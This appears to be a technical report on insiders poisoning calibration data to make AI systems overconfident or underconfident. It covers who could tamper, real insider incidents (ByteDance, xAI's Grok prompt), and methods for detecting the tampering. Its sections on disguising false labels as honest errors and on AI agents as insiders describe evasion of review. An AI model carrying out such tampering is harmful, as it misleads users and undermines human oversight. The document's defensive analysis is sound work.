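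These participants found out immediately after each judgement whether they had been right, and the AI was wrong half the time, so they had plenty of errors to learn from. In the review queue, nobody looks at the released cases. Checking 50 of them would reveal about five errors where the stated confidence implies one, but these cases skip review because of the false confidence. Reviewers should notice underconfidence more easily, because they would see one case after another that needed no correction. A program with a fixed threshold does not adapt in either situation.

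#### The error lasts until the next clean recalibration

The review queue releases 800 more errors a day than users expect, or 24,000 in 30 days. Frequent recalibration alone won't stop this. The procedure in *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* recalibrates after every round of human review, but always on the same 100 examples, so wrong labels among them would distort the threshold each time.

Routine updates may still end an attack by accident. If the company adds 1,000 clean records to the 1,000 poisoned ones, the model's apparent accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, and the next fit sends the whole band back to reviewers. With only 500 clean records, the apparent accuracy is 95.3%, and the cases keep going out unreviewed. Recalibration also doesn't recall wrong answers already released, so a false entry in a vulnerability registry stays there until someone corrects it.

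### Too little confidence

An insider can also make a system send cases to human review unnecessarily. Suppose the system is right on 98% of its 10,000 daily cases, which normally go out unreviewed. In the earlier toy fit, ten mislabelled records with extreme scores raised the temperature enough to lower a correct confidence of 98% to about 92%. All 10,000 cases would then go to review. At two minutes each, that is 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 full-time reviewers. With the same costs as before, the company would spend \$40,000 a day on reviews to prevent 100 errors that would have cost \$10,000.

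Underconfidence on this scale also occurs without tampering. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products and sends any case with confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images, 237 fell below the threshold. Of these, 223 had confidence between 0.60 and 0.90, and the model was right on every one. Its only two errors were among the 14 cases below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 reviews instead of 237.

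Extra reviews also delay the cases that do need attention, and the delay grows faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, with a service rate of $\mu$ cases per unit of time and a utilisation of $\rho$, the average wait is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}.$$

When a team works at half its capacity, a case waits on average as long as one case takes to handle. At 90% of capacity the wait is nine times that, and at 95% it is 19 times.

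Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, measured the effect of lowered confidence in a system where a small model on a device answers the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a larger model in the cloud. They raised the share of cases passed on from 46.3% to 99.9% by altering the input images to lower confidence. In one simulated workload close to the cloud service's capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users rose about tenfold, though they stress that this factor depends on the workload. Their attacker has to alter each image and does not touch the calibration data. But the system uses a fitted temperature of about 2.1, and a poisoned fit that raised it would lower the confidence margin on every user's requests at once.

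Underconfidence can also prolong a review that has no fixed length. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, use a language model to divide cancer patients' treatment histories into stages. Clinicians review the least certain patients first, and the system estimates the error remaining in the group by adding up the doubt about everyone not yet reviewed:

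$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U}(1 - C_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $U$ is the set of unreviewed patients, and $C_i$ is the confidence that every decision about patient $i$ is right. It is the product of the confidences for the individual decisions, so small distortions compound. For a patient with six decisions, lowering each confidence from 98% to 92% lowers $C_i$ from 89% to 61%. If all the patients were like this one and clinicians stopped when $\varepsilon$ reached 5%, they would review 87% of the group instead of 56%. This system derives its confidences from the clinicians' earlier decisions, so those decisions are the calibration records.

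The harm can also fall on selected people. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an institution lowers a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping overall accuracy high, so that it can turn those people away and present the refusals as caution. The attack changes how the model is trained. An insider who poisons calibration data could do something similar only where the developer fits a separate calibration map or threshold to the group.

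### What Lee and colleagues measured

The most direct measurements of how distorted confidence affects decisions come from Lee and colleagues' Temperature Scaling Attack, which corrupts training rather than calibration data. The attack targets federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Malicious participants train with a distorted temperature, which makes the shared model overconfident or underconfident. The table compares a model trained without the attack to one trained under the strongest overconfidence attack, on three image datasets.

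| Dataset | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, attacked | ECE, honest | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 67.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.2% | 37.6% | 15.6% | 38.2% |

Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in each case, while ECE on CIFAR-100 rose by 145%. An attack can also improve calibration by accident. The CIFAR-100 model was already overconfident without the attack, so pushing it towards underconfidence lowered its ECE to 7.9% at one setting. These models are small and modestly accurate, and the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones.

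In the healthcare case study, ten participants trained a model to classify heartbeats from a standard arrhythmia database, and the system sent any prediction with confidence below 0.9 for checking. The overconfidence attack raised the number of wrong predictions that escaped checking from 250 to 1,812, a factor of 7.2. The underconfidence attack raised the number of correct predictions sent for needless checks from 1,647 to 8,465, a factor of 5.1. Lee and colleagues describe the wrong predictions that escaped checking as missed critical cases, although some may have been harmless mistakes. Both figures depend on the 0.9 threshold.

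The driving case study used an object detector on street scenes. The detector proposes 100 objects per image and keeps a proposal if the probability of "no object" is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the underconfident detector filled the image with false boxes, while the overconfident one could discard nearly all proposals, including real objects. The paper's abstract also applies the factor of 7.2 to false alarms in driving, but the case study gives no such count. In a third case study, a small language model trained under the attack produced repetitive and garbled text.

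Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the attacked image classifiers with four calibration methods, using between 10 and 500 held-out examples. Temperature scaling helped most but did not restore good calibration at every attack strength. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning helped little and in several cases increased the error.

The case studies are good evidence about calibration poisoning because a review rule acts on the confidence value it receives, regardless of why that value is wrong. The failed repairs are not good evidence about it, because Lee and colleagues' attack changes the network itself. Calibration poisoning leaves the network intact, so refitting the calibration on enough clean and representative records should restore the original confidence.

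### When tampering has no effect

Some decisions don't depend on the size of a confidence estimate. Changing the temperature doesn't affect a system that uses only the model's top answer. With two classes, it also doesn't affect a system that checks whether the probability exceeds 0.5, because temperature cannot change which logit is larger.

Shire and Kim (2026) confirmed this in *PIDS-Bench* with two detectors that block prompt injections, which are texts written to override a language model's instructions. Temperature scaling cut the detectors' ECE on ordinary test data by more than half, but one still blocked 38.25% of 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks and the other still blocked 47.02%, the same rates as before scaling. A poisoned temperature would also have left those rates unchanged.

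This protection applies only at a threshold of 0.5. Shire and Kim also tuned each detector's threshold for the best score on validation data, and across five training runs of one detector, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. At a threshold of 0.904, a later change in temperature would change which prompts the detector blocks. Platt scaling includes an offset, so it can change decisions even at 0.5.

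Nor does the protection extend to three or more answers. Take one case with logits of 1.8, 0 and 0, and another with logits of 10, 9 and 0:

| Logits | Top confidence at $T$ = 1 | Top confidence at $T$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The higher temperature takes the first case below 0.5 and also reverses the order of the two cases.

When a system reviews a fixed share of cases, starting with the least confident, only the order of the confidence scores affects which cases it reviews. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same cases accepted for any given share. Hu found that sending the least confident half of items to people lowered one moderation model's error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. The task had only two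 possible answers, so no temperature, poisoned or not, could have changed that result. With more answers, temperature scaling can reorder cases, as in the table, but Rabanser and Papernot regard the effect as limited. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Histogram binning offers less protection. All cases in a bin get the same confidence, so the choice of which ones to review becomes arbitrary. Tampering can also reverse the order of whole bins. If an insider lowers the top bin from 98% to 80% while the bin below stays at 88%, the most reliable cases move ahead of less reliable ones in the review queue.

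A developer can also cancel a distortion that preserves order by choosing the threshold again on clean data. With two answers, a case passes a threshold $t$ if its margin is at least $T\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. To release the same cases after the temperature has changed from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the developer needs a new threshold $t_1$ that satisfies

$$\ln\frac{t_1}{1-t_1} = \frac{T_0}{T_1}\,\ln\frac{t_0}{1-t_0}.$$

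In the toy fit, relabelling 80 errors lowered the temperature from 1.82 to 1.03. A threshold of 99.5% would then release the same cases as 95% did before. After the attack that raised the temperature to 2.89, the equivalent threshold is 86.5%. The developer can find the right threshold without knowing about the tampering or using this formula, by searching for the value that gives the desired error rate on clean cases. The same search on the poisoned records would keep the error. Changing the threshold also doesn't help a company whose policy fixes it at 95%, or users who read the stated confidence directly.

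The following designs are exposed:

- automatic release or escalation at a fixed confidence, such as 95%, that nobody re-chooses on clean data
- programs that multiply the stated chance of error by a cost
- reviews that stop when the estimated remaining error is low enough
- thresholds and prediction sets fitted to the tampered records themselves
- people who see the stated confidence and rarely learn how cases turned out

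These designs are not exposed:

- systems that use only the model's top answer, if the calibration method cannot change it
- two-answer decisions at 0.5 with temperature scaling
- review of a fixed share of cases, if the calibration map preserves their order
- thresholds chosen after calibration on clean, representative cases, if the map preserves order
- full review of every case by people who do not see the confidence estimate

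## Who has inside access and how likely an attack is

None of the publicly documented cases of insiders damaging AI systems involves calibration data. Estimates of how likely such an attack is must therefore be based on indirect evidence, mainly who can alter the data and whether those people have an easier way to cause the same harm.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security of openly published language models, defines a malicious insider as a member of the organisation developing the model with privileged access to parts of the training pipeline, such as the data, the training code or the weights. The organisation is honest, and the insider has to evade its code reviews, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release evaluations. An outside poisoner posts bad material on public websites without knowing whether or when anyone will collect it.

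Defining insiders as members of the developer's organisation is too narrow for calibration data, because many of the people who supply or label the records work for someone else. A labelling contractor or a hospital that shares patient records knows exactly which records it is handing over, and can change them in the course of its ordinary work.

### What each role can reach

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers on machine-learning systems might collude, divides the pipeline into eight roles: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider and client. The data provider turns raw data into a training set and a test set. The scheme does not include a calibration set, so the reach and traces in the table are inferences from how labelling and data tools commonly work.

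| Insider | Nearest role in the survey | What the insider can change | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Data provider | Labels on assigned records | A name or worker number beside each label, if the tool keeps individual votes |
| Labelling contractor | Data provider | All labels in a batch, the instructions to annotators, the rule for merging votes | The delivered file; the individual votes may stay with the contractor |
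| Data engineer | Data provider | Sampling, cleaning, deletion, assignment to splits | Script history and job logs; for a direct edit, perhaps only a storage access log |
| Model developer | Model trainer | Choice of calibration records, the fit itself, leaks into training | Code history and experiment logs |
| Outside data partner | Data owner | Contents and selection of its own records | The records it sent, but nothing about those it withheld |
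| AI agent with write access | None | Whatever its account permits | A command log, possibly under an account that people also use |

A single annotator usually has little power to make a system overconfident. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 records of the earlier toy set, on which the model is right 90% of the time. Each will see about ten of the model's errors. If one annotator labels all ten to match the model, the fitted confidence rises only from 90% to 91%. Raising it to 95%, the release threshold in the earlier review queue, takes 50 such labels, so five of the ten annotators would have to act together. If several people label each record, as at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the others can also outvote a dishonest one.

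This limit does not apply when annotators can choose which records they label. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes malicious crowdsourcing workers who do this. Such a worker could seek out the cases the model gets wrong. A specialist who labels every record of a rare type can have similar influence, because a few labels can determine that type's threshold.

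A lone annotator can more easily make the system underconfident, because a few wrong labels on cases where the model is very confident can distort a fitted temperature. Annotators don't normally see the model's margins, but they can guess that it is most confident on the most obvious cases.

To cause overconfidence, an annotator also has to know the model's answers, which some labelling tools display as suggestions. With such a tool, the annotator can poison the calibration set by accepting every suggestion, and the log will look the same as that of an annotator who was just rushing.

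Contractors and data engineers can each reach enough records to poison the calibration data alone. A supervisor at a contractor can change 50 labels in a file before delivering it, or tell annotators to accept the model's suggestion in doubtful cases. A data engineer can add a cleaning rule that drops every record on which annotators disagreed. These records are often the hard ones, so the rule removes many of the model's errors. The script history will show who added the rule and when, but the change will look like routine cleaning.

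An outside partner controls only its own share of the calibration data. If a partner supplies a fifth of the toy set and withholds all 20 of the model's errors in that share, the fitted confidence rises to 91.8%. To reach 95% by withholding errors, the partner would have to supply just over half the set. The developer has no record of the missing cases unless it knows how many the partner should have sent.

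Model developers have the most complete view, since they see the scores beside the labels and can calculate an edit's effect before making it. They could also pass a list of the model's errors to an annotator, who would then change the labels. The log would record only the edits of the annotator, who has no access to the model, because the developer would not have touched the file. Duddu and colleagues don't consider this arrangement, but it fits their general point that attackers have a reason to collude when one has knowledge the other lacks.

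### Whether an insider could do worse

A common objection is that calibration poisoning is a minor threat because someone with inside access could do more harm by editing the model's weights or code. This is largely right for model developers, since a developer who can set the temperature directly has little reason to change it by altering records.

Altered weights can also be harder to expose than an edited temperature. Zingg and colleagues point out that training a frontier model twice on the same data with the same code does not give the same weights, so even an outsider who could afford to retrain the model could not check its weights that way. Refitting the temperature on intact records reveals whether it was edited.

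Calibration poisoning does have one advantage for a developer, who can predict what a poisoned temperature will do. Zingg and colleagues note that the weak link between training data and behaviour may make it harder to plant a controlled weakness in a language model, because the attacker can't be sure beforehand what effect the poison will have.

The objection does not apply to people who can't access the model. Annotators have no access to weights, and in Duddu and colleagues' scheme neither data owners nor data providers can change the model's hyperparameters, such as its size. They might still be able to poison the training data. Hershkovitz cites research in which a few hundred poisoned samples planted a lasting backdoor in a large model, so anyone who can write training examples may have a more powerful option than calibration poisoning. For someone who only assigns labels, the calibration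 set is usually the better target, because each label makes up a much larger share of it than of the training set.

Calibration data may also be less well guarded than weights. Companies have reason to restrict access to weights because they are expensive to produce and worth stealing, while a file of 1,000 labelled cases has little resale value. Neither Duddu and colleagues' scheme nor Zingg and colleagues' examples of what an insider might reach mention calibration data separately, so a company that based its access rules on such lists could overlook it. But neither paper measured how well companies protect these files.

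There is better evidence that a wrong label can pass for a mistake. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics' experts often disagreed about the right code. Hershkovitz writes that poisoned labels are particularly hard to detect when the attacker mixes them with accurate ones, and cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. That study examined data quality in general and did not establish malice, so its figures don't measure how common sabotage is. They do suggest that an investigator who finds a wrong label can usually explain it innocently, which is much harder to do with code written to disrupt a colleague's work.

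The objection also assumes that the insider wants to do as much damage as possible. Someone who profits from false insurance claims needs the claims model to work normally but let certain cases through. A contractor whose pay depends on agreeing with the model gains from labels that match its answers, and an engineer under pressure to launch gains from a system that appears to need little human review. Breaking the model would defeat all these aims. The most likely attacker is therefore probably someone with a stake in particular decisions and control over many records, rather than a disgruntled developer, although no recorded case confirms this.

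### What insiders have done to AI systems

The best-documented case of an insider interfering with AI development happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern in August 2024. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes the company's notice to staff that November. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. ByteDance said the interference did not affect its official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).

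The former intern admits part of this. In a podcast in October 2026, he said he had used a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over some ten days, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng. According to the same report, a judge ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

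In a public statement that Huxiu summarises, former colleagues accuse him of much more, including tampering with several projects from March to July 2024. They say he altered shared software to double certain training updates while the logs showed normal values, and to make communication between machines fail at random, with a probability as low as one in two million. They also say he reset the modification dates on the files he had changed. He denies touching anyone else's experiments, and 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the technical timeline comes from one side of the dispute.

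If the colleagues are right, the damage looked so much like ordinary faults that it kept a team busy for months. They say they found the altered code by chance on one machine, whose login records listed only its owner and the intern. Login records would be less useful for a calibration file that dozens of people open as part of their jobs.

A Beijing court sent an engineer to prison for damaging an AI system, in the city's first criminal case of this kind. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper report citing the country's top prosecutors, says he received five years and ten months and had to pay his company about 204,000 yuan. According to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, he logged in to a decommissioned server cluster without permission in September 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of training data. However, that summary, which DoNews generated automatically, calls the deletion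 a mistake. The case shows how much data one employee could reach, but it is weaker evidence of deliberate sabotage.

In 2025, xAI staff disclosed two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In February, an executive said that an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, apparently believing that this would help. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In its statement, xAI said that someone had broken its policies and circumvented its review process to change the prompt, but did not name the person or give a motive.

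Published accounts of these incidents describe altered code, deleted data and edited prompts. None of the four prominent real-world poisoning cases that Hershkovitz presents is a documented insider attack. Three involve material that entered through public channels, such as users' messages to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and the fourth is a research study on dosing the drug warfarin.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that calibration poisoning is rare. The incidents above all had visible symptoms: training jobs stopped, data disappeared or a chatbot gave strange answers. A poisoned calibration set would cause none of these, and a company that found its system overconfident would reasonably suspect first that the cases it handles had changed. Attacks may have gone undetected or may never have happened, and the public record cannot support a numerical estimate.

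### AI agents as insiders

Companies increasingly give AI agents access to internal data, and an agent that labels or cleans records can change a calibration set just as a person can. Hershkovitz calls such agents a new category of insider, because an attacker who took one over could quietly alter the data it collects and curates. He cites a security company's predictions for 2026, not a recorded incident.

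An agent can also label far more records than a human annotator. If one agent labels the whole toy set and accepts 50 of the model's 100 errors as correct, the fitted confidence rises to 95%. Five of the ten human annotators would have to act together to have the same effect. An agent could do this without any intent to deceive, because one built on the same underlying model as the system being calibrated may make many of the same mistakes and therefore mark them as correct.

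Agents can leave a fuller trace than people, because software can log every command they run. The log would show which labels the agent assigned, but it might not show whether a wrong label came from error, a hidden instruction or something the agent learned in training. If the agent works under an engineer's account, the log may not show which of them made a change.

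## Detecting a poisoned calibration set

Developers usually check calibration on labelled cases that they held back from the fit. This check misses the tampering if an insider altered the data before the split. Suppose a company has 2,000 labelled cases on which the model is right 90% of the time, and an insider relabels 160 of the 200 errors to match the model's answers. The company then splits the pool at random, fits a temperature on one half and tests it on the other. The system reports about 98% confidence, its apparent accuracy on the test half is also about 98%, and its ECE is close to zero. An honestly fitted system would do worse on this test, because it would report 90% and look eight points underconfident. Repeating the random split doesn't help, since both halves always come from the altered pool.

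The ordinary test detects tampering if an insider alters only the calibration half after the split. To detect earlier tampering, the company needs labelled cases from outside the pool.

### Testing on an independent audit set

An audit set is a sample of recent cases that the company collects and labels separately and that the insider can't access. Ideally, someone outside the calibration team keeps it. The test compares the system's stated accuracy or coverage, $p_0$, with the rate on the audit set.

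The number of cases needed depends on how small a gap the company wants to notice. In a one-sided 5% test on $N$ cases, the alarm goes off if the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard errors below $p_0$. An honest system then triggers it about one time in 20. To detect a true rate of $p_1$ with 80% power, or four times in five, $p_1$ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors below the alarm line. Solving for $N$ gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute:

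$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For coverage of 85% where the system promises 90%, this is

$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.794}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 252.$$

The table applies the formula to three attacks on 1,000 calibration records from earlier sections. The last column adds $1/(p_0-p_1)$, a correction NIST gives because errors come in whole numbers.

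| Attack | Promised | True | Cases needed | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the 50 largest conformal scores | 90% | 85% | 253 | 273 |
| Relabel 80 errors before fitting a temperature | 98% | 90% | 37 | 49 |
| Add 50 very low conformal scores | 90% | 89.5% | about 22,600 | about 22,800 |

Detecting a gap one tenth the size takes roughly 100 times as many cases. A half-point gap, from 90% to 89.5%, is hardly worth pursuing because coverage varies by almost a percentage point between unpoisoned calibration sets of 1,000 records, and about three in ten of them would also give 89.5% or less.

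The formula treats the error count as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when few errors are expected. If the system really is 98% accurate, 37 cases contain 0.74 errors on average. The exact test, described in the SAS software manual *The POWER Procedure*, uses the binomial distribution and sets the alarm at the smallest error count that a system with 98% accuracy would reach at most 5% of the time. With 40 cases, the alarm is at three errors, and the test has a 78% chance of detecting that accuracy is really 90%. With 42 cases, a system with 98% accuracy would reach three errors slightly more than 5% of the time, so the alarm moves to four and the power drops to 62%. Power passes 80% at 54 cases and stays above it. In the manual's example about late flights, power also rises and falls as the sample grows. The approximation suggests 119 flights, but power stays above 80%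 only from 130.

These figures assume independent cases. A language model's answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes, so *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts as the sampling units. It also uses separate sets of prompts to fit a confidence correction, decide whether to adopt it and audit what remains after the correction.

An audit of the average can miss harm to a subgroup. Dey and colleagues give the example of a system that reports 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, but always fails when a question involves converting minutes to hours. Its ECE is zero. If an insider has poisoned a threshold that applies only to one type of case, the audit needs about 250 cases of that type. If that type makes up one case in 200, a simple random sample would need about 50,000 cases, so sampling the type directly takes far less work. *From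 Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly draws random samples within each confidence band.

*T-Cal* (2022) proves that without some assumption of smoothness, miscalibration can be undetectable at any sample size, because errors in opposite directions can alternate over very narrow ranges of confidence. This limit matters less for calibration poisoning, because temperature scaling changes confidence smoothly and histogram binning has a limited number of bins to test.

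### Checking the calibration data

A developer without an audit set can compare the calibration cases with live ones. *WATCH* (2025) uses conformal p-values for this, like the fraud detector described earlier, and treats extreme values as evidence of a mismatch. Live cases usually have no labels yet, so the comparison has to use scores that don't need them, such as the model's top confidence.

This comparison can reveal added records. It can also reveal that calibration records leaked into training, because the model will be more confident on cases it has memorised. It reveals deletions if they change the mix of records enough. If an insider removes the 82 least confident of 1,000 records, the cumulative distributions of the calibration and live scores differ by up to eight percentage points. With plenty of live cases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest such gap, would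 raise an alarm at about 4.5 points.

This check cannot detect relabelling, which changes neither the inputs nor the model's scores. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit for training data, where attacks aimed at particular cases leave no trace in the overall distribution.

#### Refitting without one group

Leaving out one group of records at a time and refitting shows how much each group affects the result. In the earlier toy case, if ten mislabelled records with a margin of 40 all came from one supplier, leaving out that supplier's batch raises the fitted confidence from 80% to 90%.

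Records have to be grouped by origin. Scholten and Günnemann split calibration data by a hash of each record's content, which suits their aim of limiting how many groups one record can affect, but such groups can be useless for detection. If the genuine records and the ten bad ones are split evenly across ten groups, every refit still gives 80%.

Changed labels have a smaller effect on the refit. In the earlier example, an annotator relabelled all ten of the model's errors among 100 records. Leaving out those 100 records lowers the fitted confidence from 91% to 90%, about three times the typical change for an honest annotator. It is more striking that all 100 of the annotator's labels match the model's predictions. If the model is 90% accurate, that would happen by chance about once in 38,000 times.

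This check misses tampering that affects every group equally, such as changes made by a cleaning script that runs on the whole set. It also flags honest suppliers whose cases are easier.

#### Comparing fits over time

Developers can also compare each new temperature with earlier ones. For one of Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detectors, the temperature was 2.02 with a spread of 0.07 over five training runs. In the toy case, sampling error is about 0.09, so a drop from 1.82 to 1.03 would stand out.

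A large change in the fitted temperature can also have an innocent cause. *Poisoned into Action* (2026) fitted a temperature of 0.15 on clean cases and 9.8 on a mixture. The clean fit gave much better probabilities on ordinary cases, and the mixed fit gave much better ones on cases with one kind of adversarial instruction.

An insider can also poison the set gradually to avoid a sudden change. Relabelling ten more errors at each refresh lowers the temperature by about 0.09 at first, which is no more than sampling error. After eight refreshes, the system reports 98% confidence. Comparing each fit with the oldest trusted one, as well as the latest, would reveal the trend, unless the insider poisoned the first fit and left no clean value to compare with.

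#### Relabelling a random sample

Relabelling a random sample tests the old labels directly, provided the new labellers can't see those labels or the model's answers. If 80 of 1,000 labels are false, a random sample of 200 will include about 16 of them. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for label-checking tools, points out that rechecking only the records that software has flagged measures how many flags are correct but not how many errors the tool missed. Software can also mistake a consistent labelling error for a real pattern, according to *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021).

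Honest labellers often disagree, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' experts did, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If the old and new labellers are equally careful, cases where only the old label matches the model should be about as common as cases where only the new one does. Suppose honest disagreement produces ten cases of each kind in the sample of 200. The 16 false labels would raise the first count to 26 and leave the second at 10, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

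Relabelling won't reveal deleted records or a leak of calibration data into training. It can also miss a small number of very influential records. In the toy attack, a random sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of missing all ten high-margin records. A developer who uses temperature scaling should therefore also recheck every record that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### Following up real outcomes

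Real outcomes don't depend on the calibration labels, so they can reveal any kind of tampering if the company sees enough of them. But a system's decisions often determine which outcomes anyone observes.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied models that predict the results of hospital laboratory tests so that clinicians can skip the predictable ones. Skipped tests have no results, which leaves only the ambiguous cases for evaluation. In simulations with Stanford patient records, this made the models' ability to separate normal from abnormal results look up to 20% worse than it was. In a separate simulation, calibration estimates were misleading when the outcome affected whether anyone observed it, as it does when a company hears about errors only through complaints.

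Their solution is to withhold the model's advice at random in a known share of cases and weight those cases more heavily in the evaluation. The earlier review queue could do the same by sending reviewers a random 1% of its 10,000 released cases each day. Reviewers would then find about ten errors a day, instead of the two implied by the stated 98%.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that a daily test at the 5% level will almost certainly give false alarms within a year. An honest system would trigger about 18. The paper's monitor instead limits the chance of raising even one false alarm, however long it runs. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts the CUSUM chart to calibration. The chart keeps a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a preset limit. For each outcome,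 it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is under a suspected miscalibration than under the stated probabilities. If the system reports 98% and the suspected accuracy is 90%, each error adds $\ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61$ and each correct answer subtracts 0.085. If the suspicion is right, the total climbs by about 0.08 per case on average.

Some monitors use the model's own predictions in place of missing outcome labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that methods that use no labels must make assumptions about the model's calibration to guarantee a false-alarm rate. Those assumptions are unsafe if someone may have poisoned the calibration, so the monitor also needs some true labels, which the paper's method uses to correct the bias. Real data can also break other assumptions. In *When the Martingale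 Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested an exchangeability monitor on five forecasting streams and traced its repeated alarms to the streams themselves. They recommend running such monitors on control data where nothing has changed.

### A detection test with a proof

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test for poisoned training data and proved that it detects effective attacks. The paper mainly covers trigger attacks, in which an attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch.

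The test needs one dataset known to be clean and a suspect one. For a new input, it builds a conformal prediction set from each dataset and flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. If both datasets are clean and independent, with a miscoverage level of $\epsilon$, the test flags an input with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$, or 9.75% when $\epsilon$ is 5%. In the proof, an attack is effective on an input only if the suspect data gives a set containing just the attacker's label and the clean data gives a set that excludes it. These sets have no label in common, so the test's ability to detect effective attacks follows largely from how the proof defines them.

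In experiments with 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training data poisoned and $\epsilon$ set to 5%, the test missed 2.4% of 500 patched images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of 500 clean ones. With only 0.002% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, and the test missed 48% of patched images.

The guarantee does not apply to calibration data. Calibration poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so each possible answer to a new case keeps its score and only the threshold changes. The prediction set with the lower threshold is therefore contained in the other, and the two can be disjoint only if the smaller one is empty. An insider could lower coverage from 90% to 85% without triggering the test on any case whose set still contains an answer.

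The test also requires data known to be clean. A developer with a few hundred clean, labelled cases can use them to measure coverage directly or to calibrate.

### The cleaning-filter trap

Dropping every calibration record where the model and the label disagree causes overconfidence, because it removes the model's real errors along with any wrong labels. A developer might do this to protect the calibration set, assuming that the labels in those records are probably wrong.

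Suppose the toy set of 1,000 two-answer records has 20 random labelling mistakes. About 18 fall on cases the model got right and two on cases it got wrong, so the model's measured accuracy is 88.4% instead of 90%. The filter drops all 116 records where the model and the label disagree, of which 18 are labelling mistakes and 98 are real errors. The model now agrees with every remaining label, so temperature scaling pushes its confidence as close to 100% as the software allows. This makes the system almost ten points overconfident, whereas leaving the labelling mistakes in would have made it 1.6 points underconfident.

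The filter also reduces coverage in conformal prediction. If all 1,000 labels are correct and the filter removes the model's 100 errors, it removes the 100 highest scores. The new threshold is the 811th smallest of the original scores, and coverage falls from 90% to 81%.

Milder filters have the same bias. Dropping only the disagreements where the model is very confident removes the errors that most affect a fitted temperature. Even careful relabelling is biased if it covers only disagreements, since it can correct only labels that made the model look worse and so leaves in place any wrong labels that made it look better.

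Evidence from training data supports the concern that filters remove hard cases. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested three ways of finding wrong labels among 870,514 apps. Removing the apps flagged for inconsistent predictions lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, by 0.023. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three methods flagged lowered it by only 0.0003. The paper attributes the larger drop to losing difficult cases that the model needed. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class can disappear from filtered data.

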